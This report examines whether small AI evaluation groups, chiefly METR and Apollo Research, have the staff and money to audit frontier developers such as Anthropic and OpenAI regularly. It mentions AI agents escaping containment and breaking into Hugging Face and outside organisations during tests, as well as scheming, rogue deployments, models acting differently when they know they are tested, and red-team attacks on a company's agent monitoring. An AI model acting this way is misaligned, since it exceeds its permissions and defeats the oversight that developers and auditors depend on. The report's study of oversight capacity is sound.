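# Can Small AI Evaluation Groups Audit Frontier Developers Regularly? Staff, Budgets and Workload

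## What a recurring audit of a frontier AI developer is, and who does it now

A recurring audit of a frontier AI developer is a check of whether a company that trains the most capable AI models does what its own safety policy or the law requires. Outsiders repeat the check on a schedule or at set events, such as each major release. Few audits of exactly this kind take place yet. Outsiders do test frontier models and assess the companies that build them, and a few small organisations, chiefly METR and Apollo Research, do most of the in-depth work. These *evaluation groups* are independent organisations, some of them nonprofits, that specialise in such testing and assessment. In September 2026 two of the leading AI companies pledged to give evaluation groups far more access, and people soon began to ask whether the groups had enough staff to use it.

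### Testing a model and auditing a company

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. There is no standard cutoff, and each law sets its own. For example, the Illinois audit requirement that starts in 2028 covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

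Many of these companies have published a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and calls it the first of its kind. By early 2025, Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had committed to similar plans. In outline, the company tests a model for abilities such as copying itself onto outside computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon, assigns the model a risk level based on the results, and commits not to release it until it has safeguards to match.

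The word "audit" tends to blur two things, one of which is a *model evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators use the model's behaviour as evidence and draw conclusions about the model itself. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons, and Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

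A *compliance audit* checks, against evidence, whether a developer did what its safety framework or a law requires. For the same release, it would have checked whether Anthropic kept its 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was in effect a small audit of that promise by a journalist using public documents. The journalist found that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic answered that the 2023 version was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and later added that the current version did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but Anthropic had also promised detailed "warning sign evaluations", and the current policy had none for ASL-4.

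To settle this, an auditor would have had to decide which version of the policy bound the company on release day and what counts as defining a level. More testing of Claude Opus 4 could not have answered either question. The journalist got that far because the policy's wording was public. Much of what matters for safety, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model, can be checked only from inside the company. AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argued in its founding framework that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research.

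A *recurring audit* is a compliance audit that the auditors repeat, either on a schedule or after set events. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has listed events that it thinks should prompt new tests of a model. They include a model overtaking the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training, and a significant change to a released system, such as a new tool or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). They also include advances elsewhere that let users get new abilities out of an old model. AISI's list is for testing, but auditors could reasonably use it too, and each event they adopted would add to their workload.

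### The forms that outside assessment takes

The oldest and most familiar form is the *pre-deployment evaluation*, in which outsiders test a model shortly before a company releases it. The company gives the evaluators free access to a nearly final version, and the evaluators supply the tests. The results often appear in the system card, the document that the company publishes alongside the new model.

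METR's *Evaluation reports*, a dated list of the group's model evaluations, has thirteen entries from March 2023 to November 2025. METR worked with the developer on ten of them and evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in the other three with no company involved. These evaluations can be narrow. METR's 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research and development but, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, explicitly left out whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

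Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three objections to relying on tests of the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave otherwise. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to be an embedded evaluator itself, but METR publicly made the first argument in January 2025, well before anyone was offering such a role.

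A *company-level assessment* periodically examines a whole developer, including models it uses only internally. The main example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR describes as "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed to be repeated periodically rather than tied to public releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, see the models' written reasoning, and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps with little supervision). METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity and judged whether agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It produced a private report for each company and one public report.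 The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but, according to METR (2026), had no editorial control.

METR also reviews risk reports that developers write about themselves. These reviews are perhaps the closest of its regular products to an audit. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR other material and an unredacted copy of its Sabotage Risk Report, in which it argued that the model was unlikely to cause catastrophe by working against its developer. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It also suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that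 a reviewer reporting before release does not have.

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months, with roughly an employee's access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. Embedded evaluators should report publicly on incidents, risks, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Even in the most generous arrangement to date, METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may dispute a redaction in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI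 safety push*.

Of these forms, embedding could most easily support a true compliance audit, because the evaluator already works close to the evidence. But embedded evaluators do not always check compliance. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assessments in OpenAI's first embedded programme, announced in November 2026, checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

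### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022 as ARC Evals, the evaluation division of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes started the division just after leaving OpenAI, where she worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to Wikipedia, it became an independent nonprofit under its present name in December 2023. It first measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research, and has since moved towards studying whether agents might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. METR also prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, which many developers have since used as the basis for their safety frameworks. Donations fund nearly all of its work. It takes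 no money from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model use from them.

Apollo Research started in 2023, also as a nonprofit, and has kept a narrower focus. Early on, it said it studied the ability of AI systems to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving their users or designers. It now mostly calls this scheming, meaning that an AI model covertly subverts its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming and to study how a model's awareness of being watched changes its behaviour. In 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns.

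### Why capacity became a public question

Until the summer of 2026, the size of these groups mattered mainly to people in the field. Then, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, and in September it disclosed another case. These incidents happened during testing and development, so evaluating a finished model just before release would have been too late to catch them. They are arguably less alarming than they sound, because the economic damage was small and OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. But that finding applies to the released product, and the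 worry was about what happens before release.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which gave the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors as two reasons to slow the development of AI capabilities. He proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would verify that companies keep to their safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess training itself as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to this at once, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). At the end of the month the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary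 White House accord under which each would partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Within three weeks, several of the richest companies in the world had promised to bring in outside assessors, but only a handful of groups had ever done comparable work. CNBC (2026) put METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50 and quoted Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the Wharton School, calling the field "not robust enough right now". Assessors had already been stretched in the Hugging Face investigation, which two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit carried out with six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives these details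 as part of a harsher complaint about independence. The companies were also choosing from the same few groups. METR had already placed a team at Anthropic when OpenAI named it in November as one of its first four embedded assessors.

Amodei's precedent for embedding was banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened Amodei's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said of METR's team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasted the team with large banks' resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. Krell is right that six people will have to sample. Whether sampling is good enough depends on what the audit is meant to establish, since checking a few specific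 commitments takes far fewer people than searching for anything that might be wrong.

### Auditors available, audits wanted, work per audit

Those are the three quantities that decide whether a field this small can audit frontier developers regularly, and staff time is the natural unit for comparing them. A *staff-year* is the work of one full-time person for one year. Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI, with six people for four months, comes to two staff-years if all six work on nothing else. The comparison is then between two products:

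Staff-years available per year = number of staff × assessment share

Staff-years needed per year = number of developers × audits per developer per year × staff-years per audit

The *assessment share* is the fraction of a group's staff time spent assessing developers, rather than on research, policy or operations. A headcount from a group's website overstates the staff available for assessments, because it includes operations staff and because groups such as METR and Apollo also publish research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of 40 spends a quarter of its time on assessment. That gives ten staff-years, enough for five assessments the size of Apollo's pilot. If ten are needed, either half the developers go without or each assessment gets half the staff time.

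The number of audits needed depends on the type of assessment. Pre-deployment evaluations increase with the number of releases. Company-level assessments increase with the number of developers and how often each is reviewed, so a developer that releases ten models a year needs, at least in principle, no more of them than one that releases two. Embedded evaluation is closer to a position that someone has to fill all year.

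Work per audit has the widest range. The three Hugging Face investigators spent at most eighteen person-days on site in total, plus more time on analysis elsewhere, while two staff-years is about 450 working days. The calculations above also don't account for differences in evaluators' expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, and a spare staff-year at Apollo, whose specialists study deception, would be a poor substitute.

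## Staff and budgets of METR, Apollo Research and similar groups

METR has roughly 40 employees and Apollo Research perhaps 25 to 45, and in both groups most people do something other than assess developers. METR is easier to describe because, as an American nonprofit, it must publish a tax return. Apollo has been a company since early 2026, and its published updates give neither a total headcount nor a budget, so some of the figures for it are estimates. Transluce, SecureBio and Redwood Research also examine developers' work, apparently with a handful of people each.

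### METR

In November 2026 METR's website listed 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff, not counting leadership and policy staff. Adding the chief executive, Beth Barnes, and the president, Chris Painter, brings the total to at least 34. CNBC reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, so 40 is a fair guess. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites an earlier Business Insider figure of around 35, from before METR announced new funding in August. That suggests some growth over the year, though the difference is within the error of these counts.

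"Technical staff" is also a broad label. One of the 25 is Tom Cunningham, an economist who joined METR from OpenAI to research AI capabilities. METR has also turned some of its infrastructure contractors into full-time employees. These people support assessments, and some may take part in them, but not all 25 would be available for a developer's audit.

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, 99.7% of its revenue, and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax return figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Salaries, including those of executives, came to about $4.1 million, or half of spending. The rest presumably included contractors, benefits and offices. METR ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months of spending at that rate.

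METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. In October 2024 the project raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research institution RAND. *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, published by METR, gives its share as about $17 million. That share is more than all the contributions on METR's 2024 return, so METR must have booked part of the money in another year. RAND (2024) said that the two groups would evaluate each new generation of frontier systems before deployment.

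METR has since changed its view of what to assess. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at release, at least for risks from misaligned AI. This matters for the workload because the Audacious money was meant for a kind of testing that grows with every new generation of models.

In late 2025, METR asked donors for 2026 funding. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes three main workstreams: risk assessment, capabilities research, and research on monitoring (the use of automated systems to catch AI agents misbehaving). METR wrote that each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The total of about $15 million is nearly twice what METR spent in 2024 and excludes some smaller projects it also hoped to begin. Risk assessment was a new workstream that grew out of METR's evaluation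 of GPT-5, which persuaded the group to try assessing risk across the whole industry.

Donors then offered far more than $15 million. On 14 August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR said it would use the money to study autonomous capabilities, track how AI systems contribute to improving AI, evaluate monitoring systems, assess risks and investigate incidents, among other things. CNBC compared the $71 million with the $13.6 million of 2024. The comparison shows how quickly donors' interest has grown, but it is a poor guide to annual spending because a commitment can cover several years.

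The $71 million would last almost five years at the $15 million a year of the 2025 request, but its duration depends mostly on pay. METR's recent job advertisements list salaries of up to $503,000, about twice the highest salary on the 2024 return. Suppose that the average salary is now $300,000 and that other costs still equal pay. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, since rent does not rise with salaries. A staff-year would then cost $600,000, and $71 million would cover about 118 of them, enough for the present staff for three years. METR could spend the money sooner by hiring faster, but Barnes told Business Insider that the shortage was of talent, not money.

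METR refuses payment from AI companies and cannot take donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. This probably costs it a lot of money, since those employees are among the people most likely to be rich and worried about AI. It does receive government money. Britain's AISI is a donor, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models, on how to assess loss-of-control risks.

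### Apollo Research

Apollo started with much less money. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, supported it in June 2023 and later recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes a growing group that lacked secure funding. It had hired five full-time staff in six months and had three teams, working on evaluations, governance and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). It had about nine months of spending in reserve and was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists. Fundraising had taken a meaningful amount of its leaders' time away from technical work and management, which a headcount does not show. Lee Sharkey, who signed the update as chief strategy officer, also led the interpretability work, so any time he spent on grant applications left him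 less time for research.

Apollo was also already earning money from commercial contracts, some with governments and some with frontier AI companies, whose money METR does not accept. On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said it was doing so because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026).

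Some evidence supports that reasoning. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, according to CNBC. But METR raised $71 million as a nonprofit within months of Apollo's announcement. Apollo could not have known this would happen, and METR's donors might not have given to Apollo. Still, lack of money now looks like a weaker reason for an evaluation group to become a company than it did in January.

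Apollo's change of legal form brought in investment, but not directly for assessing developers. The venture capital firm 50Y led a seed round, a young company's first substantial outside investment, which Apollo said it had raised to build out its products. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. To keep investors from changing its direction, Apollo reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, holds the first. The second will be created only when the board, which had three seats in January, grows to six.

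Apollo's product, Watcher, lets a company's security staff see what its AI coding agents are doing and block dangerous actions. A monitoring team with a research half and a product half builds it, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Experience building monitors could in principle help auditors judge other people's monitors, but for now the work competes with evaluations for staff. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* groups the company's staff into leadership, science, monitoring and product, governance, infrastructure and security, and operations, and only the science group is mainly concerned with how models behave.

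According to the May update, Apollo was hiring in London and San Francisco. It had three people in San Francisco and hoped to have more than ten there by the end of the year. An office in Washington was due to open in June to work on policy and national security. These figures don't give Apollo's total staff, but its past hiring allows a rough estimate. Apollo hired five people in the second half of 2024, and at that pace it would have hired about 19 more by November 2026. If it had between 12 and 20 staff at the end of 2024, which is an assumption, it would now have 31 to 39. Allowing for departures and any faster hiring after the seed round widens the range to 25 to 45.

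The only figure for Apollo's budget is a guess by the blog Astral Codex Ten, which a wiki page titled *Apollo Research* reproduces. It put METR at $5 million a year and Apollo at $15 million. METR actually spent well over $5 million in 2024, so the Apollo figure is probably unreliable too. If it was meant for 2024, it is also hard to reconcile with Apollo's own account. Nine months of reserves at that rate would have been about $11 million, a lot for a group whose leaders were struggling to find recurring seven-figure grants. The $15 million figure may be closer to the truth now. With 25 to 45 staff at $300,000 each, all costs included, Apollo would spend between $7.5 million and $13.5 million a year, though both the headcount and the cost per person are guesses.

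### Transluce, SecureBio and Redwood Research

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names it alongside Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The engagement lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

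Reuters reports that Anthropic has put SecureBio in the first of three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio had already done a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they cannot be trusted. It worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses.

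For all three, the visible evidence of capacity is the staff they have assigned to a developer, and there is little of it. Redwood assigned one employee for three weeks, or about 15 working days. By contrast, thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company in the same programme, for more than $5 billion, about 70 times what METR had raised in its best half-year.

### How many of them assess developers

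The number of METR staff working on assessments can be estimated from funding or from known assignments. Risk assessment was one of three workstreams with equal funding requests in late 2025, and a third of METR's 25 technical staff is about eight people. The estimate from assignments starts with the six METR employees inside Anthropic. METR is also assessing misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Other staff review the companies' risk reports and test models before release. Allowing two to four people for the OpenAI work and two to four for the reviews and tests gives a total of 10 to 14.

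METR therefore probably has 8 to 14 of its about 40 people working on assessments, or 20% to 35%. The number may be closer to 8 if the team at Anthropic does not work there full-time, or if it also writes METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, which seems likely.

METR's list of updates shows eight published assessments of developers between March and early November 2026: four reviews of company risk reports, two pre-deployment evaluations and two attempts to break a company's monitoring. The Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation bring the total to ten in about eight months. The assessments vary widely in size, so METR could not keep up this rate if all of them were full audits.

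The rest of METR's staff also do work that is useful for audits. METR's research includes a trial with around 40 software developers to measure how much AI speeds up their work, a longer set of tasks for testing what agents can do, and experiments on how easily a model can hide what it is doing from a monitor. Its first Frontier Risk Report relied on four of METR's own benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, including one in which agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure. Staff who build tests do not count towards the assessment share, but if METR moved them all to assessments, its tests would soon be out of date for new models.

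Apollo is harder to place because in May 2026 it ranked evaluations as the "second priority" on its scheming research team's agenda, saying that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The agenda had shifted from testing models for scheming to the *science of scheming*, the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. The same update said that evaluation campaigns were still central to the agenda, and Apollo continued to assess models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dated July 2026, and in November Apollo committed six people to OpenAI for four months.

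Apollo has six people at OpenAI and up to two testing other models, so six to eight at any one time, or between about an eighth and a third of its staff. The average over a whole year is lower, because the OpenAI pilot takes two staff-years and the other testing might add one or two. Apollo therefore supplies three or four staff-years unless it takes on another engagement when the pilot ends.

Apollo's priorities also show how fast such a share can change. In December 2024 the group planned to do more pre-deployment testing in 2025, and by its own account it ran evaluations for all the major labs that year. By May 2026 testing had become its second priority, and by November a large part of the research staff was working on it again. A developer or regulator that wanted an annual audit would need more than Apollo's current goodwill, such as a contract that pays for a standing team.

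The estimates for the other three groups are guesses based on the size of their known projects. They are two to five people at Transluce, one to three at SecureBio, and one or two at Redwood. A dash in the table marks a figure too unreliable to give.

| Group | Legal form | Staff | Money | People assessing developers, late 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | 32 named technical and operations staff in November 2026, per METR; fewer than 50 full-time in October 2026, per CNBC | Spent $8.2 million in 2024, per ProPublica; about $71 million in commitments announced in August 2026, per METR | 8 to 14 |
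| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation, announced January 2026 | 25 to 45 (estimate); 3 in San Francisco in May 2026, per Apollo Research | Early grant of $2.2 million, per Open Philanthropy; seed round announced in January 2026, per Apollo Research | 6 to 8 |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | – | – | 2 to 5 |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | – | – | 1 to 3 |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | – | – | 1 or 2 |

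The last column adds up to between 18 and 32 people. Much of that range rests on guesses about team sizes, so the true number could fall outside it, but only a large error would put the number in the hundreds. These people also have different specialties, so not all of them could work on any one audit.

### Next to the developers

The leading labs employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars, according to CNBC. Even at the low end of those ranges, with 2,000 employees and $20 billion raised, a single lab would have about 50 times METR's staff and more than 60 times the highest estimate for all five groups' assessors. METR's $71 million would be less than 0.4% of what that lab has raised.

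Evaluation also costs far less than training the models it examines. The same blog guessed that OpenAI might need $25 million to replicate METR's and Apollo's testing, and that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Both numbers are rough, and the second was a forecast, but even if testing cost ten times more and training ten times less, testing would cost at most a tenth as much as training.

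Total headcount exaggerates the gap, however, because most of a lab's employees sell products, run data centres or do other work that no safety auditor needs to follow. A fairer comparison is with the staff whose work the evaluators check. At Anthropic, METR's team has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, so the useful ratio is six outsiders to however many people work on those teams. That could be a much better ratio than one to several hundred, and the evaluators' work would be easier if the company's staff prepared their evidence for an outside reader.

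## How many developers and model releases there are to audit

Between five and 22 companies count as developers to audit, depending on the definition. Under almost every definition, most of the work comes from the same five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They released at least 19 models in the first nine months of 2026. Auditing each of the five once a year would mean five audits, while assessing every release would mean about 25 assessments a year. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the EU's voluntary code of practice already includes something close to assessing every release.

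### Which companies count

METR's December 2025 review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists 12 companies with a published safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, the AI start-ups Cohere and Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42.

All 12 had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul and four more joined later. The remaining eight had promised a frontier safety framework but had not published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

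A company with a framework gives auditors something to check, but it may not have agreed to be audited. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). It found that OpenAI's framework required outside security audits for models at its "High" capability level, Google DeepMind's mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard, and Meta's and xAI's did not mention audits at all. The frameworks also cover different risks. Cohere's deals with harms such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, so an audit of Cohere would have little in common with one of Anthropic.

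The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has the longest list of names. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Many of the 22 are not frontier developers, because the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to any provider of a general-purpose model. They include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and ServiceNow, which sells business software.

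The safety chapter applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* put the number of companies with such models at 5 to 15 worldwide. Probably about seven of the 22 signatories have one: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. This is an estimate, since companies rarely disclose how much computing they use. Signing the safety chapter does not show that a company has such a model either, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* invites companies without one to sign that chapter too. Meta is not on the list because it declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

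Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have published frameworks and signed the EU code. Nvidia signed, although its main business is selling the chips that the others train on. The accord has no threshold of computing power or revenue, so the signatories are simply the companies that were willing to sign, and the list is a poor guide to who trains the riskiest models.

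The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of every "large frontier developer", and companies cannot opt out. The term covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small lab in a group with enough revenue meets that condition whatever the lab itself earns.

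The state has not published a list of the developers that qualify. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly do. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese groups Alibaba and Baidu easily have the revenue, but it is harder to tell whether they have trained a model that large. That gives a range of five to ten developers. Mistral AI and Cohere probably fail at least one of the two tests.

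An official count should be available in 2027. From 1 January that year, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require companies that pass the same two tests to file a disclosure statement, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will give only a minimum count, because companies that ignore the law won't be on it.

| Company | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 | EU code, September 2026 | White House accord | Passes Illinois's two tests (estimate) |
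|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Magic, Naver, G42 | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
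| Alibaba, Baidu | No | No | No | Possibly |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI | No | No | No | Unclear |
| **All companies** | 12 | 22, including 14 not shown | 6 | 5 to 10 |

### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese companies add almost nothing to the counts based on voluntary promises. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI made the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no framework for DeepSeek or Alibaba either. No major Chinese developer has signed the EU code or the White House accord.

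The laws are broader on paper. Illinois makes no exception for foreign companies, and a provider that doesn't sign the EU code still has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. It is less clear what Illinois or the EU could do about a developer that has no local office and doesn't answer letters. An auditor could do even less without the company's cooperation. For the next few years, a realistic estimate of demand should probably leave out Chinese developers.

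Many of these companies publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Illinois's act does not exempt them. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying", among other things, which includes publishing the weights. Open weights make model evaluations easier because outsiders can test the model without permission, as METR did with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. But outsiders can learn little from the weights about whether the developer followed its own safety procedures.

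Companies that retrain open-weight models might also need audits, even if they never trained a large model from scratch. Illinois counts the computing power used in a model's original training run plus any later training that a developer applies to an existing model. On a broad reading, a company with $500 million in revenue could become a large frontier developer by retraining someone else's open-weight frontier model. This is less likely under New York's wording, because the company must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Illinois's legislators probably meant the narrower reading too, but if the broad one prevailed, the number of companies to audit could grow well beyond ten.

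### Releases in 2026

The table below lists releases by the five main developers from January to September 2026. The dates come from company announcements, published test results and press reports, such as AFP's on GPT-6 Astra and 9to5Mac's on Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share a system card, so they count as one release. A dash means no known release.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
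|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (by March) | – | – |
| April to June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) | – | – | Muse Spark (8 April) | – |
| By July or August, exact date unclear | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Grok 4.5 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | – | – | – | – |
| August | – | – | – | Muse Glimmer (10 August) | Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
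| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (late September) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September, restricted access) | Muse Spark 1.3 (1–3 September) | – |
| **Total in nine months** | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Per year at that pace** | 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The table lists 19 releases in nine months, or about 25 a year. The true number is higher. For instance, OpenAI's version numbers jump from 5.3 to 5.6, which suggests that the table is missing at least one release. Some of the gap between Anthropic and the others may come from better records of Anthropic's models. The average of five releases per developer per year is safer to plan with than any single column, but it is also a minimum.

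What counts as a release is also partly subjective. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited group of customers and Gemini 4 Argon began with restricted access, so most people could not use either model on the day it was announced. Some models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, are specialised versions of a more general one. Someone who counted only each company's new flagship could reasonably arrive at half the total.

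The releases also come in clusters. Claude Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all came out between 1 and 3 September. September had seven of the year's 19 known releases, more than three times the monthly average. The true ratio is probably lower, because the table is more likely to miss models from earlier in the year.

This matters most for pre-deployment evaluations. If each one took three weeks and 25 a year were spread evenly, evaluators would have one or two in progress at any time. In mid-August 2026 they would have had four, for four different companies that would all have wanted results by the same week. The evaluators could not have started much earlier, because nearly final versions of the models would not have existed. A company-level assessment has no such deadline, so evaluators can schedule it for a quieter month.

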